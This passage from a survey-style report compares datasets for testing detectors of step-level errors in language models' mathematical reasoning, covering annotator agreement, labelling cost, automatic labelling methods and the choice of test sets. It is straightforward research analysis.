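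Even these annotators found the work difficult. The ProcessBench experts told Zheng and colleagues that they hesitated when they weren't sure how to solve a problem themselves, which made them slower and less accurate, so the researchers gave them reference solutions. Pandit and colleagues also provided official solutions, and let annotators use the internet, mathematical software and language models. Before the main work, they ran several rounds of practice on three solutions and revised the instructions in response to the annotators' comments.

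ProcessBench shows most clearly how often experts disagree. Three experts first labelled each solution. If they disagreed, the team added a fourth and then a fifth, and kept the solution only if three of them agreed. The team discarded about 30% of the solutions overall. It also removed under 1% because the final answer was wrong but the experts found no error.

Among the solutions they kept, the first three experts agreed at these rates:

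| Source of problems | Flawed solutions | Clean solutions |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (grade school) | 66.7% | 95.9% |
| MATH (competition) | 59.4% | 91.9% |
| OlympiadBench | 52.8% | 85.0% |
| Omni-MATH (hardest) | 47.8% | 80.1% |

Some of the gap between the columns is expected, because annotators who agree that a solution contains an error can still disagree on which step it starts in, while those who find no error have no step to choose. The figures leave out the discarded 30%, so agreement across all the solutions the experts read was lower. Zheng and colleagues acknowledge that the discarded solutions may come from especially hard problems, which would bias the dataset towards errors that people can agree on.

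He and colleagues report agreement as kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e),

where p_o is the observed rate of agreement and p_e is the rate expected if annotators assigned labels at random in the same proportions. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no better than chance. For whether a section contains an error, kappa was 0.744 among the three annotators and 0.843 between the two reviewers. For usefulness it was 0.670 and 0.608, so usefulness is more a matter of opinion.

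If 80% of sections were right, two people guessing in that proportion would agree 68% of the time (0.8² + 0.2²), and a kappa of 0.744 would correspond to about 92% agreement. That would be much higher than the ProcessBench figures, but DeltaBench's annotators had an easier task. They had to agree only on whether a section of about nine steps contained an error, while ProcessBench's had to name exactly the same step.

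Pandit and colleagues do not report an agreement rate or mention discarding any solutions because of disputes. Their reviewers checked existing labels, and a reviewer may accept a plausible label even if they would have chosen a different one when starting from scratch. Hard2Verify's problems are at least as hard as those on which ProcessBench's experts disagreed most, so the ProcessBench procedure would probably have rejected some of its labels. The detailed guidelines and extra hours may have made up for this, but nobody can tell without a second, independent set of labels.

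### What the work costs

Hard2Verify is the only one of these datasets with published labelling times. A solution took 90 minutes to label and 63 minutes to review on average, and the longest took up to four hours. The averages add up to about two and a half hours per solution and 510 hours for 200 solutions, which matches the paper's total of "over 500 hours". That is about 16 minutes for each of the 1,860 steps. These are minimum figures because they leave out the time the researchers spent writing and testing the instructions.

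ProcessBench required more labelling than went into the 3,400 solutions it kept, because experts also read solutions that the team later discarded. If the team discarded 30% of the solutions, it must have started with about 4,850. Based on the agreement figures, each solution it kept needed about 3.5 expert readings on average, and each one it discarded for lack of agreement would have needed five. That makes roughly 19,000 readings, or between five and six for every usable solution. More than a third of the readings went into the discarded solutions, which nobody can now use.

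DeltaBench was much cheaper, at about $15 per record, or roughly $18,500 for the whole dataset and 90 cents per section. If the $15 covers all three annotators and both reviewers, they received about $3 each for a trace that averages 4,400 tokens. DeltaBench does not report hours, but $3 seems too little to pay for the kind of reading that Hard2Verify's solutions received. Even so, DeltaBench lists high cost as the dataset's first limitation.

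We can use these numbers to estimate how long experts would take to build the missing dataset, which would label every step of a strong model's raw working. The raw working that Wang and colleagues measured was more than six times as long as Hard2Verify's solutions. At the same speed, labelling one such trace would take more than 16 hours, and labelling 200 would take over 3,000. The estimate is rough because experts could skim the many repetitions in raw working, but would have to judge abandoned attempts and corrections separately.

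*A Survey of Process Reward Models* claims that checking becomes "exponentially" harder as problems get more difficult. Testing this would require labelling times at several levels of difficulty, and Pandit and colleagues' times cover only one. The closest evidence is from ProcessBench, where the average number of experts needed to settle a flawed solution rises from about 3.5 on grade-school problems to 3.6, 3.7 and 3.8 on the three harder sets. The increase is slow and steady, but these averages leave out the discarded solutions and any extra time each expert needed. They support the claim that checking gets harder, but not that it gets exponentially harder.

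### Documented causes of the shortage

The best-documented reason so few groups label errors by hand is the cost of expert time. Technology companies led the work on four of the six datasets (OpenAI on PRM800K, Alibaba on ProcessBench and DeltaBench, and Salesforce on Hard2Verify), as we would expect if money were a barrier. Pandit and colleagues also hired their annotators through Turing, a company that specialises in this kind of work.

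Disputed labels are the second documented reason few groups label real model errors by hand. Disputes make each record more expensive and remove some of the hardest ones from the dataset. Paying for more experts helps only up to a point, because adding two more still left nearly a third of ProcessBench's solutions unsettled. The problem is probably worst for errors subtle enough that experts miss them or argue about them, and these matter most for testing strong detectors.

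Datasets also become outdated. Step labels apply only to a particular piece of text, so a new model's solutions need new labels even when the problems stay the same. Zheng and colleagues justified ProcessBench partly by saying that the problems in earlier datasets had become less challenging for recent models. In their own tests, OpenAI's o1-mini scored 87.9 on ProcessBench, and within a year Pandit and colleagues made a similar argument against it. All three detectors that Pandit and colleagues compared caught errors by Claude Sonnet 4, the weakest of their three solution writers, more easily than errors by the other two. If that holds generally, a dataset of old models' errors makes detectors look better than they would on new models' errors. We can't tell from this evidence how fast datasets become outdated.

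### Plausible causes without direct evidence

Companies that sell access to leading models generally show customers at most a summary of the raw working, so outside researchers can label only the written-up solution. This could explain why Hard2Verify contains only written-up solutions, since all three of its models are commercial. But Pandit and colleagues give a different reason, which is that they wanted proofs set out as an olympiad contestant would write them. They might have chosen this format even with full access to the raw working.

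Secrecy can't be the whole explanation either. Developers of open reasoning models let anyone read the raw working, and He and colleagues collected it from one commercial model too. Researchers could label raw working from stronger open models today. The length of these traces is probably a bigger obstacle, given the estimate that each takes 16 hours to label.

Companies may also have labels that they do not publish. Step labels are useful for training process reward models, so a company that pays for them has a reason to keep them from competitors. It also has a reason to keep test sets private, because published labels can leak into training data. There is a market for expert annotation, served by firms like Turing. But we cannot infer from this how many private step labels exist, and OpenAI, Alibaba and Salesforce all published theirs in these cases. If large private collections do exist,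 the shortage is partly a lack of access, and a company's claims about its own detector may depend on data that outsiders cannot check.

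## Making labels without experts

Labeling Hard2Verify took about 16 minutes of expert time per step, so many groups look for methods that need less expert time. They can plant errors in correct traces, have a model finish the solution many times and count how often it succeeds, ask a strong model to judge each step, or choose problems in which a program can check every step. All of these methods produce labels in bulk, but what the labels mean, and therefore what a detector's score on them means, depends on the method.

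### Planting errors in correct traces

Anyone who writes an error into a correct trace knows where it is. Singh, Nambi and Vineet (2025), in *Exposing the Achilles’ Heel*, used fixed rules to do this for most of MWP-MISTAKE, a dataset of mathematical word problems. They started from 535 correct solutions to problems ranging from middle school to college level, and made six faulty versions of each by applying one rule at a time:

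- swap numbers around
- replace numbers with random ones between 0 and 100
- swap arithmetic operations
- insert an unrelated step
- change the order of the steps
- delete a step

The rules used to edit the traces in MWP-MISTAKE imitate common student mistakes. Two of the rules, reordering steps and deleting steps, produced a third of the 3,210 edited traces. Singh and colleagues acknowledge that these two changes don't introduce an explicit error, but the dataset still labels all of the resulting traces as wrong.

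The dataset also has 1,216 flawed solutions by three small models. The researchers kept solutions with a wrong final answer, and volunteers checked that the reasoning contained a mistake. Nobody edited these solutions, so the errors are the models' own.

PRMBench contains edited solutions from PRM800K and has about 80,000 step labels. Song and colleagues group its tests into three categories (simplicity, soundness and sensitivity), so a detector gets a score for each category and an overall score.

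Zhang and colleagues built LensBench by inserting errors into long, raw reasoning traces, where swapping a number would often produce nonsense. They took traces from a public collection and kept those with at least ten "planning units", which are stretches of text divided at phrases such as "wait" or "alternatively". GPT-5.4 filtered out traces that already contained errors. In the remaining traces, it looked for plausible places to insert an error, chose a type that would fit, and rewrote the passage to keep the whole trace coherent. People then discarded rewrites that were incoherent or ambiguous.

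Planted errors may be easier or harder to find than natural ones in ways that have little to do with reasoning. Suppose a program takes a correct solution to x² − 6x + 8 = 0 and changes the factoring to (x − 1)(x − 5), but leaves the next step, which says that the solutions are 2 and 4. A detector can catch this error without expanding the brackets, because the two steps disagree. A model that made the same mistake itself would probably go on to write 1 and 5, so the steps would agree. Rewriting the later steps removes this clue, but the new passage may still differ in style from the surrounding text, and a detector trained on such data could learn to recognise the style.

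Planting errors lets researchers include as many errors of each type as they need, even types that seldom occur naturally. They can also compare each flawed trace with its correct original, so the difficulty of the problem can't explain the result. LensBench had enough logical errors for Zhang and colleagues to show that their detector missed more than half of them, whichever of five underlying models it used.

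It is harder to say whether planted errors rank detectors in the same order as natural ones. Singh and colleagues tested nine models on both halves of MWP-MISTAKE. GPT-4o came first on both, with an F1 of 80 on the edited traces and 94 on the small models' solutions. A small Llama 3 model trained on mathematics came second on the edited traces but fourth on the natural errors, behind Claude 3 Opus and GPT-4. The researchers suggest that GPT-4o and others detected natural errors more easily because those errors spread over several steps, while an edit usually affects only one.

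That explanation may be right, but the scores can't confirm it, because the rankings partly reflect how readily each model labels traces wrong. The small-model half has no correct traces, so a detector that labeled everything wrong would get a perfect F1. On the edited half, six out of seven traces are wrong. If the F1 there also treats wrong traces as the positive class, the same detector would score 92, higher than any model in the comparison.

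*Process Reward Models Meet Planning* tests five process reward models on both PRMBench, which has injected errors, and ProcessBench, which has natural ones. The models rank in the same order on both, except that third and fourth place are swapped, but the gaps between them are very different. Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B and Skywork-PRM-7B are 31 points apart on ProcessBench and less than half a point apart on PRMBench. The two benchmarks use different formulas and different problems, so the kind of error can't explain the whole contrast. Within PRMBench, Skywork leads by 82 to 52 on simplicity and Qwen leads by 71 to 57 on soundness, so an overall score on injected errors depends heavily on the mix of error types that the researchers chose.

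### Counting how often a model can finish the solution

Monte Carlo labels don't require anyone to read the step. A model, usually called the completer, gets the problem and the trace up to step t, and finishes the solution several times. The estimate for step t is

c_t = (continuations that reach the right answer) / (continuations sampled).

Eight continuations per step is common. Some groups train on the fraction that succeed. Others convert it to a yes-or-no label, usually by counting a step as right if at least one continuation succeeds. *Improve Mathematical Reasoning in Language Models by Automated Process Supervision* (2024) does this, and uses binary search to reduce the number of continuations. The completer starts from the middle of a flawed solution. If any continuation succeeds, the search moves to the second half, and otherwise to the first. A 16-step solution then needs about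 32 continuations instead of 128. But the search relies on continuations failing after the first error, and a good completer can often recover from it.

A wrong step can get the label "right" if the completer recovers from the error. Suppose the problem asks for the larger solution of x² − 6x + 8 = 0, which is 4, and the trace contains the faulty factoring (x − 1)(x − 5). In six of eight continuations, the completer keeps this factoring and answers 5. In the other two, it expands the brackets, sees that the constant is 5 instead of 8, factors again and answers 4. The estimate is 2/8 = 0.25, which is above zero, so the wrong step counts as right. If the problem asks for the sum of the solutions instead, the completer doesn't have to recover. Continuations that keep the faulty factoring also reach the correct answer, 6, so the estimate is 1.

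The opposite mistake happens when the completer is weak. Suppose the problem is to find the remainder when 7¹⁰⁰ is divided by 13, and a trace begins by correctly stating that 7¹² leaves a remainder of 1. Since 100 = 8 × 12 + 4, the answer is the remainder of 7⁴ = 2,401, which is 9. A small model might make a mistake in this arithmetic in all eight completions. The estimate would then be 0, and the correct first step would be labeled "wrong".

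Sampling more continuations mislabels fewer correct steps but more incorrect ones. Suppose the completer reaches the right answer 10% of the time from some step. All eight continuations fail with probability 0.9⁸, or 43%, so the step has a 43% chance of being mislabeled if it is correct and a 57% chance if it is incorrect. With 64 continuations, almost all such steps would be labeled correct, including the incorrect ones.

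Xie, Xu and colleagues found in *Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning* (2026) that a stronger completer doesn't help much either. Monte Carlo labels from seven models matched the human labels in PRM800K on only 61% to 67% of steps, and the largest model, with 32 billion parameters, did slightly worse than one with 1.5 billion. Errors in the human labels may explain some of the disagreement, since PRM800K's annotators qualified if they agreed with reference labels more than 75% of the time. But that was the minimum, and their errors probably don't explain all of it.

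In *SCAN*, Ding, Shi and colleagues (2025) measured the noise against ProcessBench's expert labels and found it was 56.2% with Llama 3.1 8B as the completer and 51.8% with Qwen2.5-Math-7B. These figures appear to count traces in which the method put the first error in the wrong place, so they aren't comparable with Xie and colleagues' figures for single steps.

Ding and colleagues also looked at where the mistakes occur. They had each completer attempt every problem 16 times from scratch, and called its success rate its self-confidence. The completer tended to put the first error too early on problems it rarely solved. On problems it usually solved, it tended to put the error slightly too late, because it could repair the trace for a step or two after the real mistake.

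To reduce the noise, they keep problems that the completer usually solves. Just before the suspected error, they also replace yes-or-no labels with the fraction of continuations that succeed, divided by the completer's self-confidence (the rate at which it solves the problem from scratch) and capped at 1. For example, if the completer solves a problem half the time from scratch and succeeds in three of eight continuations, the adjusted value is 0.375 / 0.5 = 0.75. The noise fell to 19.1% for Llama and 29.4% for Qwen. Some of the improvement presumably comes from dropping hard problems, which are the ones most needed for testing strong detectors.

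Xie and colleagues tried to remove the effect of recovery. They used a second model to check whether each successful continuation explicitly corrects the step in question, and they stopped counting those that do as successes for that step. In the factoring example, this would remove both successes and give the step its correct label. Agreement with the human labels rose to between 67% and 71%.

Some groups save more computation by not examining solutions whose final answer is right. Han, Buntine and Shareghi (2025), in *Uncertainty-Based Methods for Automated Process Reward Data Construction and Output Aggregation*, label every step of such a solution right. When the final answer is wrong, they first test the steps where the model's uncertainty rises most, then label everything from the error onwards wrong. These shortcuts reduced the computation needed to produce 40,000 training examples.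 In a test set, however, they would make a detector lose points for correctly flagging a wrong step in a solution with a right final answer. ProcessBench's experts found a wrong step in about half of the right-answer solutions to the hardest problems.

Labelling everything after an error as wrong also fails for raw reasoning, where a model often corrects itself. In *Beyond the First Error*, Yang, He and colleagues (2025) tested existing process reward models on two sets of solutions with right final answers. One set had no errors, and the other had errors that the model later corrected. A process reward model trained on Monte Carlo labels accepted 79% of the error-free solutions but only 27% of the corrected ones.

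Long traces also make the labels less reliable. Yang and colleagues had two completers of similar size label the same 1,000 solutions. The two agreed on only 79% of steps, and agreement fell as the solutions got longer. Longer traces take more computing to label too, because every continuation is long. Yang and colleagues used about 23,000 hours of computing on A100 chips to label nearly a million steps, or 83 seconds per step. That is still much cheaper than paying an expert, but Monte Carlo labelling works worst on long raw working, where test data is scarcest. It also needs a final answer to compare with, so it can't label most proofs.

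### Asking a model to judge each step

A strong language model can label reasoning steps much as an annotator would, following detailed instructions that include rules for unedited reasoning. Yang and colleagues told their labelling model to mark a step wrong if it builds on an earlier error, and right if it corrects the error or starts a new, valid approach. These rules handle recovery from errors much better than labelling every step after the first error wrong.

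How well the labels agree with human judgement depends heavily on the model. Yang and colleagues had people with bachelor's or graduate degrees review labels by three models on solutions to competition problems:

| Labelling model | Labels that reviewers accepted |
|---|---|
| o1 | 96.3% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 72.6% |
| GPT-4o | 66.8% |

The reviewers saw each model's verdict and explanation before they decided, which may have made them more likely to agree. But they rejected a label if either the verdict or the explanation was unreasonable, so some rejected labels may have been correct but badly explained. Labels from people who hadn't seen the model's output would have been better evidence.

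Even when 96.3% of step labels are correct, many solutions contain a wrong one. The solutions in this study averaged about 13 steps on the easier of its two problem sets. If labeling mistakes were independent, 39% of those solutions would contain at least one (1 − 0.963¹³). The mistakes probably cluster in difficult solutions, so the true share may be lower, but the labels would then be least accurate on the difficult solutions.

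These models date from 2024. Newer ones are better at the task, but they also have to label harder material. GPT-5's balanced F1 of 85.8 on Hard2Verify's steps roughly indicates how well its labels would match expert labels on olympiad solutions. Labels of that quality are useful, but a detector that scored 90 on a test set labeled by GPT-5 might be better or worse than GPT-5.

The more serious problem is circularity, because the labels favour detectors that share the labelling model's mistakes. In the earlier example of 100 steps, 40 of them wrong, suppose the labelling model catches 32 of the wrong steps and marks the other 8 as correct. A detector built on the same model flags the same 32 steps and gets a balanced F1 of 100. A perfect detector flags all 40, but 8 of its flags count as false alarms. Its specificity is 60/68, or 88%, and its balanced F1 is 94, so it ranks below a detector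 that misses a fifth of the errors.

Yang and colleagues' own comparison may have a milder form of this problem. They trained their process reward model on labels from o1, and used o1 together with human annotators to label the test set. Their model had an F1 of 82.8 on the steps, compared with 76.8 for the best of the others. It may well be better, but it also had the advantage of learning from one of the test set's labellers, under the same rule for steps that follow an error, while the other models had learned other conventions. The human annotators reduce this advantage but may not remove it.

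Using a labelling model from a different developer than the detector's is a precaution, but the two models can still make similar mistakes if they were trained on similar text. Having experts label a random sample of the steps would show how often the labelling model is wrong and on what kinds of steps.

### Letting a program check the steps

In some problems, fixed rules determine whether a step is right. *Process Reward Models Meet Planning* uses planning problems, where the task is to get from a starting position to a goal through allowed moves. Suppose block A sits on block B, and the goal is to have B on A. "Pick up B" is impossible because A is on top of it. "Lift A off B" is the best first move. Putting A back on B afterwards is allowed but only returns the blocks to their starting position.

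The researchers wrote such problems in a formal language called PDDL. At each position, their program samples several moves, some of them impossible, and gives each one a value:

| Kind of move | Value |
|---|---|
| Impossible | 0 |
| Possible, but the goal can no longer be reached | 0.25 |
| Forces a return to an earlier position | 0.5 |
| Valid, but not part of a shortest plan | 0.75 |
| Part of a shortest plan | 1 |

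These values come from a planner that always finds a shortest plan. The program uses a template to turn each move into an English sentence, then makes the best move and repeats from the new position. This produced 984,974 labelled steps from 14,714 problems, using ordinary processors and no language model. The values follow from the rules, so they don't depend on anyone's judgment.

But the values measure more than correctness. A move worth 0.75 is valid but inefficient, so a defect detector should usually accept it. Because the program always continues from the best move, it doesn't produce the long chains of reasoning built on an earlier mistake that make real traces hard to judge. The templates also give the sentences a uniform style that real traces don't have.

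On the planning test, process reward models that had seen no planning data had average balanced F1 scores between 0 and 57, while those trained on it scored between 86 and 91. Training on planning data raised Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B's score from 31 to 91, but its score on ProcessBench, a mathematics test, only rose from 73.5 to 73.6. A high score on the planning test is therefore weak evidence that a detector can find errors in mathematics.

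The data was more useful when added to other training data. When the researchers added it to PRM800K, a model's average F1 on the non-mathematical subjects in MR-Ben rose from 27.6 to 33.5. They suggest that planning teaches a model to check whether a step's conditions hold, which is useful in any subject.

Running the real program gives equally exact labels for traces of code execution, and the errors in those traces can be natural. But a program can run without crashing and still do the wrong thing, which *Rewarding the Scientific Process* (Qiu, Du and colleagues, 2026) calls a silent error. In one of its examples, a model analysing deforestation writes code to draw a 5.5 km risk zone around proposed roads and reports that it has saved the map. The code runs normally, but the zone is missing from the map.

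A crash doesn't prove that the reasoning was bad, either. In another example, a model guesses a column name in a data file, gets an error message, and can use it to learn how the file is organised. Qiu and colleagues treat such steps as neutral exploration. Exact labels therefore require a rule that compares each claim with the true result, and few kinds of reasoning have such a rule. No program can currently decide whether an informal argument in medicine or law has skipped a necessary justification.

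### Which labels suit training and which suit testing

Training can work with surprisingly noisy labels. Xie and colleagues first trained a process reward model on ordinary Monte Carlo labels, and it scored 30.4 on ProcessBench. Removing successes that depended on recovering from an error raised the score to 44.3. They then used the model's predictions to revise labels that differed strongly from them, and retrained the model several times, raising the score to 57.4. All three versions used the same 128,000 traces.

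Ding and colleagues' cleaned-up labels did slightly better overall than human ones. A model trained on their larger dataset averaged 59.1 on ProcessBench, compared with 56.5 for one trained on the human-labeled PRM800K. But on error-free solutions to OlympiadBench problems, their model was correct 48% of the time, compared with 87% for the model trained on human labels. The human labels are therefore better for anyone who wants few false alarms on hard problems.

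*The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning* (2025) compares three sources of training labels. Models trained on human labels did best on ProcessBench with the least data, followed by those trained on model-written labels. Models trained on Monte Carlo labels did worst despite having the largest dataset. At picking the best of eight solutions, models trained on human and model-written labels did about equally well, at 64.9% and 65.3%. Rough labels may be good enough for choosing between whole solutions, but finding the exact wrong step requires better ones.

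These researchers could tell how well each kind of training label worked because ProcessBench has expert labels. A test set with noisy labels could not have shown this reliably. A detector that agreed with PRM800K's human labels on every step would have an accuracy of only 61% to 67% against Xie and colleagues' original Monte Carlo labels, and a worse detector with the same tendencies as the completer could score higher. Monte Carlo labels are therefore suitable for training but not for deciding which detector is best.

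Model-written labels are also good for training, and usually better than Monte Carlo labels for locating errors. They can be used to test detectors if experts have checked a sample of the labels and the detectors aren't closely related to the labelling model. Even then, a difference between two detectors is weak evidence that one is better if it is smaller than the labelling model's error rate.

Researchers can test detectors with planted errors or rule-checked steps because they know what they changed or can verify each step. These tests are best for specific questions, such as whether a detector notices a deleted step or an impossible move. Failing one shows a real weakness, but a detector that passes may still miss the errors that strong models make on their own. Claims about those errors require natural traces whose labels experts have at least checked.

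## Choosing a test set for a detector

No published dataset suits every detector. Before trusting a score, it helps to check whether the test set's difficulty still separates detectors, whether the detector could have seen the set in training, whether the set's traces resemble those the detector will be used on, and whether any labelled data is left over for tuning. A dataset often meets one of these criteria but not another. ProcessBench has 3,400 traces, which is plenty for tuning, but its problems have been public for years. Hard2Verify has newer problems but only 200 traces.

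### Difficulty

On the first-error task, the process reward model Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B fell from 78.3 on ProcessBench to 37.3 on Hard2Verify. Some detectors lost even more. Pandit and colleagues found that the critic Llama 3.3 70B fell from 58.0 to 2.5. Anyone who chose Llama for its respectable ProcessBench score would have had an almost useless detector for olympiad proofs.

The paper's explanation is that weak detectors pass nearly every step on hard material. Llama's results fit this well. In the every-step task, it passed 98% of the right steps but also 90% of the wrong ones. In the first-error task, it was correct on 41 of the 42 clean solutions but only 2 of the 158 flawed ones.

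For example, in a solution to a problem from the 2023 olympiad shortlist, Gemini 2.5 Pro makes a general claim but proves it for only a single input. The annotators marked the step wrong, but Seed-OSS-36B, a mid-sized open model, accepted it without mentioning the unproved generalisation. Pandit and colleagues also note that critics that are better at solving hard problems tend to catch more errors, so a detector may need some ability to solve a problem before it can check a solution.

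The explanation fits the process reward model less well. Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B missed 78% of the wrong steps, but it flagged at least one step in 78% of the flawed solutions. It correctly identified the first error in only 28% of them, and it flagged at least one step in 44% of the clean solutions. Much of its difficulty was therefore in locating the errors, which changing the threshold may not fix.

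### Do rankings carry over?

A fall in scores from one test set to another matters less if the same detector is best on both. Eight detectors have first-error scores on both ProcessBench and Hard2Verify. The ProcessBench scores come from Zheng and colleagues, except those for the two Qwen2.5-Math-PRM models, which come from later papers.

| Detector | Type | ProcessBench | Hard2Verify |
|---|---|---|---|
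| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B | Process reward model | 78.3 | 37.3 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B | Process reward model | 73.5 | 32.5 |
| Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct | Critic | 61.2 | 16.4 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Critic | 58.0 | 2.5 |
| Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct | Critic | 52.2 | 18.9 |
| Skywork-PRM-7B | Process reward model | 42.1 | 8.4 |
| Skywork-PRM-1.5B | Process reward model | 36.4 | 7.5 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | Critic | 32.6 | 16.0 |

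The top two critics rank the same on both sets, and 21 of the 28 possible pairs are in the same order. Four of the seven reversals involve Llama, which drops from fourth to last. The scoring also differed: on ProcessBench, Zheng and colleagues took a majority vote over eight answers from each open critic, while the Hard2Verify scores for these critics come from one answer each. The ProcessBench ranking is therefore a fair guide to large differences on Hard2Verify, but a poor one for deciding which of two middling critics is better.

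Detectors can also rank differently on different parts of one dataset. On ProcessBench's grade-school problems, Skywork-PRM-7B scored 70.8 and a model that Zheng and colleagues trained on PRM800K scored 68.2. On the hardest problems, Skywork scored 21.0 and the other model scored 44.3. The average over all four parts doesn't show this reversal, so the score on the part closest to the intended use is a better guide.

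PRMBench, which uses injected errors, can rank detectors differently again. *Efficient Process Reward Modeling via Contrastive Mutual Information* (Lee, Hong and Lee, 2026) compares several process reward models trained on the same 80,000 solutions with different automatic labels. The paper's own method, CPMI, rates a step by how much it raises a model's probability of giving the right answer compared with plausible wrong answers. A competing method, PAV, adds a measure of progress to the usual Monte Carlo label. The PAV model led by 36.6 to 34.6 on ProcessBench, but the CPMI model led by 58.8 to 49.6 on PRMBench.

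For long raw working, the closest available comparison is from Wang and colleagues, who ran some of their detectors on both Hard2Verify and DeltaBench in the every-step task. On Hard2Verify, single runs of the open model gpt-oss-120b scored 67 to 69, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 73.7, and a panel of three gpt-oss-120b runs scored 82.3. On DeltaBench they scored 53 to 56, 58.4 and 61.5 respectively, so the order was the same, but the panel's lead over Opus was 3.1 points instead of 8.6.

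All the DeltaBench scores are close to 50, the score expected from random guessing. The traces may be hard to check, but the scoring rule also contributes. Wang and colleagues followed DeltaBench's evaluation code, which counts a section as wrong if annotators marked it as an error or as not useful. A detector therefore loses credit when it correctly accepts a section that is true but not useful. This makes a low score on DeltaBench weaker evidence that a detector is poor at finding defects than the same score on Hard2Verify.

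### Which sets still separate detectors

A dataset is saturated when the best detectors score so close to its ceiling that their scores no longer show which is better. The ceiling is usually below 100, because even a perfect detector would lose points wherever a label is wrong. Zheng and colleagues acknowledge that ProcessBench may contain wrong labels, especially on its hardest problems.

ProcessBench was already close to saturated for strong critics in 2024, when OpenAI's o1-mini averaged 87.9, with 93.2 on the grade-school part and 82.4 on the hardest part. In 2026, Sun and colleagues measured Gemini 3.8 Flash at 83.4, though other models may have scored higher. Wang and colleagues consider two of the four parts, the grade-school and MATH problems, effectively saturated.

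Whether a test set is saturated depends on which detectors are being compared. ProcessBench still works well for comparing small process reward models. Han and colleagues scored ten of them, each with 7 or 8 billion parameters, and the average scores ranged from 23.5 to 73.5. The best of them reached only 66.3 on the hardest part.

Models of this kind also have room to improve on PRMBench. The detectors that Lee and colleagues trained on Monte Carlo, PAV or CPMI labels had overall scores between 38.8 and 60.7. These models have only 4 billion parameters, so we can learn little from their scores about whether PRMBench would separate strong critics. PRMBench's overall score can also hide real differences, as it did for Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B and Skywork-PRM-7B.

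Hard2Verify is harder to judge. In the every-step task, GPT-5 scored 85.8 in 2025. When Wang and colleagues repeated the test in 2026 with the same prompt and the newer GPT-5.4, they got 85.3. Their panel of five strong models, including GPT-5.4, scored 84.4. The best detectors may have stopped improving at this task, or errors in the labels may make it hard to score much above 85. We can't tell which, because Hard2Verify has no published agreement rate. Having new experts judge the steps on which GPT-5.4 and the labels disagree would help us find out.

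Below that level, Hard2Verify separates detectors well. The other single models in the same experiments ranged from about 50 for MiniMax-M3 to 73.7 for Opus 4.6. The first-error task is probably the better of the two tasks for comparing the strongest critics, because GPT-5 scored only 69.7 on it, which leaves more room for stronger critics to score higher.

### Could the detector have seen the test set?

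A test set is contaminated if its problems, solutions or labels were in the detector's training data. A detector trained on only the problems and their answers has an advantage, but it still has to find the errors. If it was trained on the labels, it could reproduce them without using the traces.

ProcessBench takes its problems from old public test sets, so a detector may have memorized the answers. This would help with most of the flawed traces, because 1,700 of the 2,221 traces that contain an error also end in a wrong answer, which the detector could spot without checking the reasoning. In the physics experiment by Yeadon and colleagues, having the correct answer helped critics a lot with such traces. The benefit would probably be smaller on ProcessBench, because the detector must also identify the right step.

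Newer problems reduce the risk. The 80 problems in Hard2Verify became public on these dates:

| When the problems became public | Number of problems |
|---|---|
| July 2024 | 10 |
| December 2024 to April 2025 | 35 |
| July 2025 | 35 |

When the dataset came out in October 2025, nearly half of its problems were less than three months old, so few models could have trained on them. But by October 2026, every problem had been public for more than a year, along with official solutions to many of them, and the labelled traces had been on Hugging Face for a year. A model that remembers an official proof can probably check another proof of the same problem more easily. ProcessBench gave its annotators reference solutions for much the same reason.

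In August 2026, Wang and colleagues still described Hard2Verify as the most contamination-resistant public dataset of its kind that they knew of, because its problems were chosen to be newer than typical training cutoffs. That was a good argument for the models of 2025. To apply it to the 2026 models in their experiments, they would need to compare each model's cutoff with the dates above, and the paper does not do this.

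All of this makes contamination likely in places, but doesn't demonstrate it. The best-documented case is PRM800K, a training set that shares some problems with ProcessBench. Zheng and colleagues removed the shared problems before training their own process reward model. A model trained on all of PRM800K was trained on those problems, with other solutions to them, but we can't tell from the overlap alone whether this raised its score. Measuring the effect would require training the model twice, with and without the shared problems.

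The training data of commercial models is secret, so any evidence that they trained on a dataset has to come from their behaviour. One test is to give the model the start of a solution from the dataset and see whether it can reproduce the rest word for word. Another is to compare its scores on old and new problems of similar difficulty. The drop in scores from ProcessBench to Hard2Verify doesn't isolate the effect of age, because the newer set also has harder problems, stronger solution writers and stricter labels. A slightly better comparison is between Hard2Verify's ten problems from July 2024 and those from July 2025. A much higher score on the older problems would suggest that the detector had trained on them, although ten problems are too few to prove anything.

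### Do the traces resemble the ones the detector will meet?

Length is the easiest property to check. Wang and colleagues measured every solution in both datasets, in tokens:

| Dataset | Mean | Median | 90th percentile | Longest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProcessBench, GSM8K (grade school) | 264 | 248 | 391 | 917 |
| ProcessBench, MATH (competition) | 510 | 430 | 968 | 1,897 |
| ProcessBench, OlympiadBench | 759 | 700 | 1,235 | 1,967 |
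| ProcessBench, Omni-MATH | 755 | 715 | 1,213 | 2,142 |
| Hard2Verify | 2,008 | 1,383 | 3,924 | 12,577 |

They left ProcessBench out of their experiments mainly because of these lengths. A longer solution has more places where an error could be and more earlier steps for a detector to track. Besides the risk of contamination, they objected that two parts of ProcessBench are too easy and that smaller open models wrote the solutions.

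These are good reasons for anyone testing a detector meant for long traces, but Hard2Verify only partly meets the need for long examples. A few very long solutions raise its mean length, and half of its solutions have 1,383 tokens or fewer, well within ProcessBench's range. The raw traces that Wang and colleagues collected from the open model Nemotron 3 Super averaged about 13,000 tokens, longer than the longest solution in Hard2Verify.

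Long traces can also drop out of a test. On DeltaBench, Opus 4.6 returned empty responses for the 10 longest of the 1,236 traces, even after several attempts. Wang and colleagues excluded these traces for every detector, which means all detectors are compared on the same traces but hides a failure that a user would notice. A report on a detector should include the number of traces the detector couldn't process.

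The share of wrong steps matters as well. In Hard2Verify, 42% of steps are wrong. In the raw working from Nemotron, a panel of four open models flagged only 2.9% of steps, though nobody has checked these flags, so the true share is unknown. The false-alarm rate also differs between the two. On Hard2Verify, a panel of the same four models plus Nemotron wrongly flagged about 14% of the right steps. On the raw working, the rate can't have been much above 3%, since the panel flagged so few steps in total. The steps there are shorter and often trivial, which probably makes most of them easy to accept. A user who applied the 14% to raw working would expect several times too many false alarms.

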